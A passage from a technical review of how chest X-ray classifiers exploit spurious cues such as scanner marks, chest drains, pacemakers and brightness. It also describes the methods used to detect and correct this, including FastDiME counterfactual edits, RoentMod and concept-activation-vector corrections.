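Other marks identify the machine. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, August 2026) examines PadChest images from two manufacturers, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. The Imaging Dynamics images have an "R" in the corner. The paper gives counts for each scanner and diagnosis, from which readers can calculate each scanner's frequency among images with and without each finding. Its counts for sex, and for chest drains in the ChestX-ray14 test set, allow the same calculation.

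| Cue | Finding | With the finding | Without it | AUROC of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips scanner | Cardiomegaly | 51.2% | 49.6% | 0.51 |
| Female sex | Cardiomegaly | 56.3% | 49.0% | 0.54 |
| Philips scanner | Pneumothorax | 89.8% | 49.6% | 0.70 |
| Chest drain | Pneumothorax | 63.5% | 45.8% | 0.59 |

The scanner's manufacturer and the letter "R" are almost useless as cues for cardiomegaly in these images. For pneumothorax, a classifier given only the manufacturer would have an AUROC of 0.70. An artefact that is harmless for one label can therefore be a serious problem for another in the same collection. The drain figures are rough because software supplied the drain labels for images of patients without a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five of those images and found that three showed a drain the software had missed.

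### Looking for shortcuts inside MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues tested whether these cues affect MedCLIP, a vision-language model whose training data included CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 probes, small linear classifiers that each predict the diagnosis from the activations at one depth. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

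The idea comes from earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts. Noise spread over the whole image made a network overconfident in its early layers, while a small coloured square made it overconfident in its later layers. A scanner's noise pattern might therefore show up in the early layers and a chest drain in the later ones.

For cardiomegaly, the final probe had an AUROC of 0.905, with 0.917 on Imaging Dynamics images and 0.893 on Philips images. Confidence rose at similar depths for both scanners, whether or not the heart was enlarged, and stayed fairly low. Pedersen and colleagues saw no sign of a shortcut in these results. There was little to find because, as the table shows, scanner use hardly differs between patients with and without cardiomegaly. They did not divide the cardiomegaly images by pacemaker or view, the two cues most likely to matter, so the result does not rule out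 shortcuts based on either.

The pneumothorax results looked more suspicious. On ChestX-ray14, confidence for the positive cases jumped in the late layers, and among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. On PadChest, confidence for the positive cases jumped in the early layers, as expected if the model used a scanner shortcut, but the test set had only four positive images from Imaging Dynamics. All the probes, including the cardiomegaly one, were also overconfident, so a good AUROC again did not guarantee usable probabilities.

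The researchers found errors in the data: duplicate images, patients recorded with two different sexes, and a skull radiograph with labels for lung disease.

### Brightness and image processing

Machines and hospitals also process images differently, which can change the brightness, contrast or sharpness of the whole image, so cropping can't remove these cues. If a hospital's portable machines produced slightly brighter images than its fixed ones, brightness would correlate with the AP view and therefore with illness. CheXpert's JPEG files were all histogram-equalised, which should reduce simple differences in brightness but not in noise or sharpness.

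Pahde and colleagues tested the effect of making brightness correlate with the label. They brightened 10% of the cardiomegaly images in their CheXpert subset and none of the others, then trained VGG16, an older image network. Its accuracy was 0.83 on unaltered test images and 0.52 when they brightened every test image. By the formula above, brightness alone would have an AUROC of 0.55 in the training data. But every brightened training image was positive, so the network could learn to treat brightness as a reliable sign of cardiomegaly.

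Jabbour and colleagues instead used blur, applying a smoothing filter of one strength to some images and a slightly different strength to the rest. A network identified the filter with an AUROC of 0.73, 0.85 or 0.98, depending on the pair of strengths. The researchers then applied one filter to the training images of all patients with heart failure and the other filter to everyone else's. Without this link, the AUROC for heart failure was 0.82. With it, a network pretrained on public radiographs scored 0.83 for the pair of filters that was hardest to distinguish, 0.64 for the middle pair and 0.59 for the easiest, because it relied on the difference only when it was easy enough to detect.

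These associations were all artificial. They show that a network will use a processing difference as information even if nobody intended it that way, but they don't show how often such differences accompany cardiomegaly in practice.

### Age, sex and training on skewed data

A patient's body also contains cues, and Jabbour and colleagues measured how well networks can detect them. They used their own data from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and repeated some of the tests on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

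| Attribute | Their patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older age (over about 60) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |

Networks could even predict whether a MIMIC-CXR patient was married (AUROC 0.65) or had Medicaid (AUROC 0.70), the American public insurance for people on low incomes. They probably did this in part by estimating age.

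Age correlates with the cardiomegaly label at 0.19 in CheXpert and 0.22 in MIMIC-CXR, among the highest age correlations of the 14 labels. The label's correlation with sex is practically zero in both datasets.

The researchers tested whether networks would exploit such attributes by training them on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis always went together, then testing them on patients for whom the two were unrelated. When the attribute was sex, the AUROC for heart failure in their own patients was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training on balanced data, and the AUROC for pneumonia in CheXpert was 0.63, compared with 0.82. Pacemakers were the only attribute for which skewed training did no measurable harm, but only about 40 patients in that training set had heart failure, too few to conclude that pacemakers don't cause the same problem.

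The researchers proposed transfer learning as a remedy, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another. They first trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then on diagnosing pneumonia in their own patients, where age and diagnosis were not linked. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on the skewed heart failure data. The frozen layers compute features that were useful for pneumonia, and training the last layer only changes how those features are weighted. The table shows the results when all the training patients with heart failure were over 63 and the others were younger.

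| Training | AUROC for heart failure | How well the same scores separate older from younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, no earlier radiographs | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| All layers, after public collections | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Last layer only, after public collections | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Last layer only, after public collections and pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Transfer learning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, a large gain even for a test on 111 patients. The second row suggests that some of this gain came from training on many more radiographs rather than from avoiding the shortcut. Age and heart failure were unrelated in the test set, so the last column would be 0.5 if the scores ignored age. The best network's value was 0.73, so it still gave older patients higher scores.

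The method also needs a related task without the same skew. When Jabbour and colleagues linked the blur filter strongly to pneumonia as well, most of the benefit disappeared for the two easier pairs of filters. A suitable first task for cardiomegaly may be hard to find, because all of CheXpert's 14 labels except pneumothorax are significantly correlated with age.

### When it is reasonable to use a pacemaker

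Pahde and colleagues distinguish artefacts that are irrelevant to the task, such as a device maker's watermark, from those that have a medical meaning but do not cause the condition. A classifier clearly should not rely on an "R" in the corner of the image, but a pacemaker is harder to dismiss as a cue because it is evidence of heart disease, and pacing can itself enlarge the heart.

Doctors routinely use this kind of evidence. Someone unsure about a borderline heart outline could reasonably lean towards "enlarged" on seeing a pacemaker. One of the prompts that Xia and colleagues evolved for cardiomegaly contains similar advice, to give weight to known heart disease or old age "even if the X-ray is subtle". Jabbour and colleagues accept that such correlations can be informative when they hold across hospitals, but see a problem with those that do not.

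How strongly a pacemaker suggests an enlarged heart depends on why people have one. In the invented example, pacemakers were five times as common in patients with enlarged hearts, so seeing one multiplies the odds of enlargement by five. If the outline alone suggests a 30% chance of enlargement, the pacemaker raises it to 68%. At a clinic where everyone has a pacemaker for a slow heartbeat and enlarged hearts are no more common than elsewhere, the same classifier would still return 68%, even though the pacemaker is no longer evidence of enlargement and 30% would be the better estimate.

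Even where the correlation between pacemakers and cardiomegaly holds, it is of little use to the doctor, who already knows about the pacemaker and wants to know what the radiograph adds. If the score already reflects the pacemaker and the doctor then factors it in again, the doctor counts the same evidence twice.

The AP view magnifies the heart, so a classifier that recognises the view should require a wider outline before labelling the heart enlarged. If it instead raises the score because AP patients tend to be ill, the adjustment goes in the wrong direction. Hiding the view from the network would prevent both adjustments.

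The wording of the question also affects what counts as evidence. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches for shortcuts in pneumothorax classification on CheXpert. One version looks for features that mark a tube or drain, and another looks for any cue that is not itself evidence of a pneumothorax. A drain is strong evidence that a patient had a collapsed lung but poor evidence that the lung is still collapsed, so it might or might not count as a shortcut in the second version. Similarly, a pacemaker is good evidence of heart disease but much weaker evidence of a wide heart.

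Testing a classifier against radiologists' labels does not establish whether it relies on pacemakers either. The radiologists who labelled CheXpert's test set could see any pacemaker in the image. If pacemakers influenced their judgement of borderline hearts, a classifier with the same bias would score higher for agreeing with them.

A hospital would need to know how much pacemakers change a classifier's scores before deciding whether its use of them is acceptable. To test this, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edit the pacemaker out of the image and leave the rest unchanged. They point out that comparing patients with and without pacemakers is not enough, because the two groups differ in other ways too. If patients with pacemakers also tended to have a particular text marker on their images, we could not tell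 from a difference in AUROC whether the classifier was using the pacemaker or the marker.

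## Measuring reliance on a pacemaker by removing it from the image

Comparing a classifier's scores on images with and without a device, as researchers did for chest drains, can suggest that it uses the device as a shortcut, but the scores could also differ widely if the classifier ignored the device.

Suppose a cardiomegaly classifier responds only to the width of the heart, and its scores for normal and enlarged hearts follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. Many patients with pacemakers have advanced heart disease, so their enlarged hearts might score two standard deviations above normal hearts on average. In patients without pacemakers, the difference might be only one standard deviation. The AUROC would then be 0.92 for patients with pacemakers and 0.76 for those without.

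The comparison can also miss a real shortcut. If a classifier added the same amount to the score of every patient with a pacemaker, the order of patients within each group, and therefore each group's AUROC, would stay the same.

A more direct test is to give the classifier the same radiograph with and without the pacemaker and compare the two probabilities. Real pairs do not exist, because a radiograph from before the implant shows the heart at an earlier time and often in a different position. Researchers therefore edit the original to make a counterfactual image, a version with one feature added or removed and the rest kept. The edit has to look natural, because the classifier might respond to something like a black box covering the pacemaker.

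### How FastDiME edits a radiograph

Weng and colleagues developed FastDiME to make such edits. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Because this network was trained on chest radiographs, it can replace a pacemaker with plausible ribs and lung. A pacemaker classifier guides the edit. Both networks are separate from the cardiomegaly classifier under test.

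FastDiME first adds random noise to the original image. After t steps, the noisy image is

x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε,

where x₀ is the original, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise builds up. For radiographs, FastDiME stops at step 160 of 400, so part of the original still shows through.

FastDiME then removes the noise one step at a time. At each step, it also nudges the image to reduce a loss that measures both how far the pacemaker classifier's output is from "no pacemaker" and how far the image has moved from the original. To add a pacemaker, it uses "pacemaker" as the target instead.

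The pacemaker classifier needs a reasonably clean image to give useful guidance. DiME, the method's predecessor, makes one at every step by running the whole remaining denoising process, and then discards it. Starting from step 160, this takes 160 + 159 + … + 1, or 12,880, extra runs of the denoising network. FastDiME instead rearranges the noise formula to estimate the clean image in one calculation:

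estimated clean image = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) × ε̂) / √a_t.

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, which the method already needs at each step. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.50, the noise is 1.00 and a_t is 0.64, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 1.00 = 1.00. If the network estimates the noise at 0.90, the estimated clean pixel is (1.00 − 0.6 × 0.90) / 0.8 = 0.575.

The estimate is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurred in the early steps. Blur does little harm when the target is a compact object such as a pacemaker. The average also gives steadier guidance than DiME, which draws a new random image each time.

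On 1,000 photographs of faces, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes, and FastDiME took 46 minutes. Weng and colleagues also compare FastDiME with GMD, which makes a similar one-step estimate but computes its guidance by backpropagating through the denoising network. GMD took 1 hour and 46 minutes and used more than twice as much memory as FastDiME.

FastDiME also limits where the image can change. Halfway through the denoising, it starts to mark the areas where the edit differs most from the original. These areas, plus a margin, form a mask M, and the method restores the original everywhere else:

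new image = M × edited image + (1 − M) × original.

The method does not need a hand-drawn mask. Weng and colleagues tested different settings on 202 CheXpert images with pacemakers. With their chosen settings, removing the pacemaker changed the pacemaker classifier's probability by 0.76 on average, and the average pixel difference was 0.090. A stricter threshold for marking changes reduced the pixel difference to 0.036, but it also reduced the change in probability to 0.65. A tighter mask therefore preserves more of the patient's anatomy but may leave more of the pacemaker in the image.

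### Where the pacemaker labels came from

CheXpert has a single label for all support devices, so the experiment needed separate pacemaker labels. These do not appear to come from Jabbour and colleagues, whom Weng and colleagues cite when they introduce pacemakers as a suspected shortcut in CheXpert. Jabbour and colleagues labelled pacemakers by hand only in their own patients at the University of Michigan, and used only age and sex for CheXpert.

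In the appendix to the FastDiME paper, Weng and colleagues give a different source for the pacemaker labels. They describe the labels as their own, made with LabelMe, a program for annotating images by hand. They do not report how many people labelled the images or how well the annotators agreed. A pacemaker is usually easy to spot, so the pacemaker labels are probably a smaller source of error than the cardiomegaly labels.

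### The cardiomegaly experiment

Weng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on three sets of 1,395 CheXpert images. Pacemakers appeared in 100% of the cardiomegaly cases in one set, 75% in another and 50% in the last, where pacemakers and cardiomegaly were unrelated. The team tested each model on 349 images with the same mix as its training data and on 388 balanced images. Half of the balanced images showed an enlarged heart, and half showed a pacemaker. The team then used FastDiME to edit every balanced image, removing the pacemaker if there was one and adding one if not.

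| Cardiomegaly cases with a pacemaker in training | AUROC, matching test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, balanced test after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The model with the strongest shortcut had by far the best score on matching test data, but it did little better than guessing on balanced data, where pacemakers were unrelated to cardiomegaly. The 75% model's score dropped less because it had also learned other features of the images.

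The 100% model could also have used other features that accompany pacemakers, such as signs of age. If the edits work as intended, they change only the pacemaker.

For each balanced image, Weng and colleagues subtracted the classifier's probability after editing from its probability before. They averaged the absolute changes, then averaged the signed changes separately for images that originally had a pacemaker and those that did not.

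| Cardiomegaly cases with a pacemaker in training | Average size of change | Signed change, pacemaker removed | Signed change, pacemaker added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

A positive value means the probability fell. Removing a pacemaker lowered the 100% model's probability of cardiomegaly by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. Both changes are in the direction expected of a model that treats a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart.

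The 50% model's average absolute change of 0.12 needs a different explanation, because pacemakers were not correlated with cardiomegaly in its training data. Its signed changes average close to zero, so the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. This would happen if editing disturbed each image slightly without consistently raising or lowering the probability. It is reasonable to treat 0.12 as the method's background level in this experiment and count only larger changes as evidence of reliance on pacemakers.

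By that standard, the 75% model's 0.15 is barely above background. The signed changes are clearer because random disturbances tend to cancel over many images. If individual changes vary about as much as they did in the 50% model, the 95% margin on an average over 194 images is roughly 0.02. The drop of 0.14 after removing a pacemaker is far outside that margin, but the rise of 0.03 after adding one is hard to distinguish from the 50% model's rise of 0.02. The margin does not cover differences between training runs, which could also shift these averages.

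The background level depends on the task. In the same study, models trained on balanced data had average changes of 0.03 for chest drains in pneumothorax images, 0.09 for ruler marks in photographs of skin lesions and 0.14 for smiles in a test of age prediction. A hospital that edited pacemakers out of its own radiographs would therefore need its own control, such as a similar model trained on balanced data, and could not assume a background of 0.12.

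The size of the change also depends on how extreme the model's probabilities are and how completely the editor removes the device, so a change of 0.36 does not mean that pacemakers account for 36% of the model's decisions.

### What the editor may get wrong

The main risk is that FastDiME alters the heart along with the pacemaker. If it had learned to link the two, as the image generator used by Kumar and colleagues had, it could narrow the heart when it removed the pacemaker. A classifier that correctly responded to the narrower heart would then appear to rely on the pacemaker.

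The mask reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it, because a pacemaker's wires run into the heart. On a 224-pixel image covering 43 cm, the mask extends about 2 cm around each marked point, which is wide enough to allow a change of the few millimetres that matter in a borderline heart.

Weng and colleagues also trained their pacemaker classifier only on images with cardiomegaly, so it had less opportunity to use an enlarged heart as a clue to a pacemaker. It could still have used the degree of enlargement.

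The 50% model provides an indirect check. If removing a pacemaker regularly made the heart narrower, this model's probability of cardiomegaly should have fallen, but it hardly changed on average. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model with an AUROC of 0.73 might miss small changes in the heart. Measuring the cardiothoracic ratio before and after each edit or asking radiologists to compare the images would be a better check.

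An edit can also leave part of the pacemaker in the image. Guidance weakens once the pacemaker classifier changes its prediction, which may happen before the device is fully removed. Weng and colleagues attribute most failed edits to weaknesses in the classifier that guides them.

In their pneumothorax experiment, a model trained with a chest drain in every positive case had an AUROC of 0.98 on matching data and 0.65 on balanced data, which strongly suggests it relied on drains. Removing the drain lowered its predicted probability of pneumothorax by only 0.04 on average, while adding one raised it by 0.22. Many of the removed drains were probably still partly visible, because in a separate test of the editor, removing drains changed the drain classifier's probability by just 0.22, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. Someone who tested only removals might have wrongly concluded that the model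 barely used drains.

FastDiME can test only for artefacts that someone already suspects, and each artefact needs labelled examples to train a new guiding classifier. After that training, the test images do not need diagnoses, because the method compares two outputs from the same model. A hospital could therefore run the test on its own unlabelled radiographs.

Weng and colleagues trained small models on deliberately skewed samples to check that stronger reliance produced larger changes, so the experiment does not show how much an ordinary CheXpert classifier relies on pacemakers. The link between pacemakers and cardiomegaly is probably much weaker in the full collection than in their 75% set.

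### Edits that leave devices in place

In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) instead edited the disease while trying to keep the devices. They changed an image until a classifier's prediction switched from sick to healthy, to learn what the classifier associates with the disease. If the classifier relies on devices, the easiest edit may be to erase a tube and leave the disease untouched. Such an edit exposes the shortcut but does not show whether the classifier has learned anything about the disease itself.

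DeCoDEx adds a device detector to the guidance:

loss = λ_c × classifier loss + λ_d × detector loss + λ_p × difference from the original.

The weights λ set how much each part counts. The detector loss rises if the edit adds or removes a device, which pushes the changes towards other areas of the image. Like FastDiME, the method works with networks that are already trained.

Fathi and colleagues tested this method on pleural effusion in CheXpert, not on cardiomegaly. In their sample, 90% of patients with an effusion had support devices, compared with 10% of healthy patients. Guidance from the detector raised the share of edits that left the detector's output unchanged from 76% to 99%. But the share that changed the classifier's diagnosis fell from 97% to 89%, perhaps because some diagnoses depended heavily on a device that the editor could no longer alter.

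The 99% figure may be too high, because Fathi and colleagues used the same detector to guide the edits and to evaluate them. The detector was also correct for only 79% of healthy patients with devices. Support devices vary in shape, size and position, so a detector for pacemakers alone might be more accurate. When Fathi and colleagues added 600 edited images to the classifier's training data, its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point among patients with an effusion but no device, and among healthy patients with a device.

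For cardiomegaly, the corresponding edit would narrow an enlarged heart and keep the pacemaker. If the classifier's predicted probability of cardiomegaly stayed high, the pacemaker would be one possible reason. Wires that cross the heart would make this edit harder than editing an effusion, which usually appears at the base of the lungs.

### Adding findings with RoentMod

A classifier can also use one disease as a shortcut for another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested for this with *RoentMod*, which adds findings to radiographs that had none. Given an image and a short text prompt such as "cardiomegaly", RoentMod adds noise to the image, then removes the noise, guided by the prompt. It combines an existing radiograph generator, trained on MIMIC-CXR, with a general image-editing method and needs no further training. Unlike FastDiME, it has no mask to confine the change.

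Cooke and colleagues assessed the edits by applying eight prompts to each of 100 MIMIC-CXR radiographs without findings. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 results without knowing the prompts. They considered 745 images (93%) realistic and found cardiomegaly in 92% of those edited to show it. The success rates for the other seven findings ranged from 70% for lung nodules to 99% for hernia and lung mass.

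The study contained no unedited radiographs, so it is unclear how often the readers would have called a real image artificial. The realism score was also lenient because it was based on optional written comments, and an image counted as realistic if the reader did not remark on its appearance.

RoentMod often enlarged the heart when the prompt didn't call for it. The readers found cardiomegaly in 92% of images with the prompt "edema", and in 35% to 50% of images for each of the other six prompts. Finding it with edema makes medical sense, since heart failure can cause both, but an enlarged heart has no obvious connection with a hernia or a lung nodule.

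This makes the results of the main test hard to interpret for cardiomegaly. Cooke and colleagues ran four existing models, including Ark+, on the original and edited images. In all four, the edits raised the probabilities of findings they had not requested. Ark+ had the fewest such increases, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. However, a model that gives a higher probability of cardiomegaly after an edit for edema may just be recognising a heart that RoentMod has enlarged.

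Cooke and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing the predictions with how often the readers had found each condition. They did not include images that had passed through the editor without gaining a finding. Such images would have provided a background level, as the 50% model did for FastDiME.

They also trained a new classifier on 65,315 real radiographs from ChestX-ray14 and 136,000 synthetic ones. Since an edit could introduce findings not mentioned in the prompt, they used the readers' results as training targets. For example, if readers had found cardiomegaly in 40% of images for some other prompt, the cardiomegaly target for those images would be 0.40. The table compares the classifier's AUROCs for cardiomegaly with those of the four existing models.

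| Classifier | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with RoentMod images | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| TorchXRayVision, ChestX-ray14 only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| TorchXRayVision, four collections | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Ark+ | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| ElixrB | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The new classifier outperformed the TorchXRayVision model whose real training images also came only from ChestX-ray14 in all four collections. The largest gain was on CheXpert, from 0.74 to 0.81. Ark+ scored 0.88 there, but CheXpert was part of its training data. The CheXpert test used 29,453 PA radiographs of adults, about 15% of the collection's frontal images, with labels taken from radiology reports. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those measured against CheXpert's panel of radiologists.

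The classifier may have improved for reasons other than using fewer shortcuts. Cooke and colleagues compared it with a downloaded model, not with a version of their own classifier trained in the same way but without synthetic images. The synthetic images also came from a generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, so they carried information from a second hospital. That information could have helped the classifier even if it still used the same shortcuts.

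## Finding and correcting learned artefacts inside a network

Reveal2Revise, a procedure that Pahde and colleagues applied to cardiomegaly, searches a trained network for artefacts that nobody has named and then changes the network so that it depends on them less. Editing a pacemaker out of a radiograph with FastDiME, by contrast, tests for a shortcut that someone already suspects and leaves the classifier unchanged. Reveal2Revise reveals an artefact, models it as a pattern in the network's activations, revises the network, and re-evaluates it. The cardiomegaly experiments used 28,878 CheXpert images with pacemaker labels from Weng and colleagues, and kept a tenth of the images for testing. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

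### Clustering relevance maps

The search starts from relevance, a measure of how much each part of the network contributed to a prediction. Pahde and colleagues compute it by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the cardiomegaly score back through the network one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a score of 4, they get relevances of 3 and 1, which the method then divides among the neurons that fed them. The relevances of the pixels form a heatmap that can be laid over the radiograph.

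Studying thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) compares them in pairs and groups similar ones. If the network uses unusual evidence for some images, those images should form a separate group. Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works only when the artefact is always in about the same place. In photographs of skin lesions, this comparison picked out the black rim left by a microscope but not rulers, which can lie anywhere in the image.

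Pacemakers also vary in position and shape. Pahde and colleagues therefore clustered relevances from a layer inside the network, keeping only each feature's highest value across the image. Two images with relevances of (4, 1) and (8, 2) count as identical, because the same features matter in the same proportion. An image with (1, 4) is far from both.

In VGG16's tenth convolutional layer, a cluster of pacemaker images was clearly separate from the other images labelled positive for cardiomegaly. Clustering the neurons instead of the images revealed a group that responded mainly to pacemakers. Another method, which looks for typical patterns of relevance within a class, found no separate pacemaker pattern, but one neuron that seems to respond to devices such as pacemakers had high relevance in every pattern the method found.

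Unlike the FastDiME experiment, this evidence comes from networks whose training images nobody had deliberately skewed towards pacemakers. But it consists of plots and example images, so it does not show how many predictions depend on a pacemaker. The method can also miss a very common artefact. When Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the positive cases in a collection of electrocardiograms, the affected cases formed a cluster that did not look like an outlier. A person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster is a shortcut or a legitimate but rare kind of evidence.

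### A direction that stands for pacemakers

The next step is to find out how the network represents a pacemaker. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so Pahde and colleagues use a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the space of a layer's activations. They fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of images with a pacemaker from those of images without one, and the classifier's weights are the CAV. Projecting an image's activations onto it gives a bias score:

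bias score = h · a(x),

where a(x) is the list of activations for image x and h is the CAV.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations of (1.0, 3.0) has a bias score of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 3.0, or 3.0. An image with activations of (2.0, 0.5) scores 1.6, so it is less likely to show a pacemaker.

The table shows how well these scores ranked test images with a pacemaker above those without one. Average precision is roughly the share of images with a pacemaker that an annotator would see while working down the ranked list.

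| Network and layer | CAV: AUROC | CAV: average precision | Best single neuron: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Vision transformer, last layer | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

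Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures and later ones to whole objects, which explains why VGG16's fourth layer is nearly useless for finding pacemakers and its tenth is excellent. The CAV usually did better than the best single neuron, but not in ResNet50's last block.

Some apparent errors were faults in the labels. Pahde and colleagues show one high-scoring image that had no pacemaker label but did contain a pacemaker. An annotator can find such missing labels by fitting a CAV to a few known cases and checking the highest-scoring unlabelled images, then correct the labels and fit the CAV again. This requires checking far fewer images than searching the whole collection.

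A good ranking does not prove that the network uses pacemakers to predict cardiomegaly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model represents from what it relies on. For instance, a model that screens job applications may represent the applicant's gender without using it to decide.

Pahde and colleagues measure reliance with the TCAV score, the share of images with the artefact for which a small step along the CAV would raise the cardiomegaly score. A share of 0.5 means no consistent effect, so they report the distance from 0.5. They give it for an artefact they planted themselves, but not for pacemakers.

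### The brightness test

The planted artefact was extra brightness in a tenth of the cardiomegaly images. When Pahde and colleagues brightened every test image, ResNet50 and the transformer lost even more accuracy than VGG16.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, all brightened | False-positive rate, unaltered | False-positive rate, all brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
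| ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Vision transformer | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The transformer classified nearly every normal heart as enlarged when the image was brightened. If it also classified every enlarged heart correctly, its accuracy of 0.25 implies about 23% of the test images were positive. If the training data had a similar share of positives, Pahde and colleagues had brightened only about 2% of the training images.

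By that estimate, a program that classified every heart as normal-sized would be right about 77% of the time, not far below VGG16's 83% accuracy on unaltered images. The estimate also implies that VGG16 found only about half of the enlarged hearts.

Clustering the images separated the brightened ones into a clear outlier group. Clustering the neurons did not help find the artefact, because the example images for a neuron that responds to brightness look like ordinary radiographs. CAVs separated brightened from unaltered images almost perfectly at every layer tested, whereas the best single neuron in VGG16's fourth layer had an AUROC of only 0.56.

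### Three ways to correct the network

Once a CAV is available, the network can be trained further with a penalty for relying on that direction. This method is called RR-ClArC, short for "right reason class artifact compensation". Its loss is

loss = classification loss + λ × (∇f · h)².

The gradient ∇f measures how much the cardiomegaly score f would change if each activation rose slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradient is (0.5, 1.0) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), a step of length 1 along the CAV raises the score by 1.1, and the penalty is 1.21 × λ. Training pushes the gradient towards a right angle with the CAV. If the gradient becomes (0.8, −0.6), for example, a step along the CAV doesn't change the score, and the penalty is zero.

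P-ClArC, the projective version, needs no training. It edits the activations each time the network runs:

new activations = a − (h · a − m) × h,

where h has length 1 and m is the average bias score of images without the artefact. If m is 1.5, the image with activations of (1.0, 3.0) and a bias score of 3.0 ends up with activations of (0.1, 1.8) and a bias score of 1.5. If the first neuron also responds to the width of the heart, nine-tenths of that evidence has gone too. Pahde and colleagues call such losses collateral damage.

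The conditional form, reactive P-ClArC, limits the damage by applying the same edit only to images that meet a condition, such as a high bias score.

All three corrections depend on the right direction, and the best direction for detecting an artefact may be the wrong one for removing it. Suppose a pacemaker raises the activation of only the first of two neurons, while high contrast raises both equally. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the effect of contrast, so (1, −1) is a good direction for detecting pacemakers. But an edit along this direction would also change the second neuron, which the pacemaker does not affect.

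For corrections, Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend a Pattern-CAV, the difference between the average activations with and without the artefact. In this example it is (1, 0), provided average contrast is the same in both groups. Fel and colleagues found a similar advantage on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst-affected group was about 90% when they penalised the difference of averages and about 80% when they penalised a classifier's weights.

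### Results of the corrections

The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images and on the same images after brightening. The uncorrected networks had the same extra training as the corrected ones, but without a penalty, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

| Correction | VGG16, unaltered | VGG16, brightened | ResNet50, unaltered | ResNet50, brightened | Transformer, unaltered | Transformer, brightened |
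|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Gradient penalty (RR-ClArC) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Projection (P-ClArC) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Conditional projection | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The gradient penalty worked best on VGG16 and ResNet50, where it nearly closed the gap between unaltered and brightened images. Pahde and colleagues point out that editing a finished network only removes a shortcut, while further training also lets the network learn something to replace it.

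Projection made both of these networks worse on unaltered images, by 6 points for VGG16 and 9 for ResNet50. Chance is unlikely to explain these drops, because the margin of error with about 2,900 test images is about 1.5 points. In the skin lesion experiment, projection cut VGG16's accuracy on unaltered images from 0.85 to 0.42.

The conditional form avoided this loss, but on brightened images it scored 0.78 and 0.76, about the same as always answering "no". Projection may have stopped the networks from flagging enlarged hearts in those images. Sensitivity after correction would show whether this happened, but Pahde and colleagues do not report it.

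None of the methods repaired the transformer. After correction, it still classified roughly nine in ten normal hearts as enlarged when the images were brightened. The gradient penalty had reduced its measured sensitivity to the CAV from 0.38 to 0.00, which suggested that the shortcut was gone, but brightness was presumably still influencing the output along some other direction.

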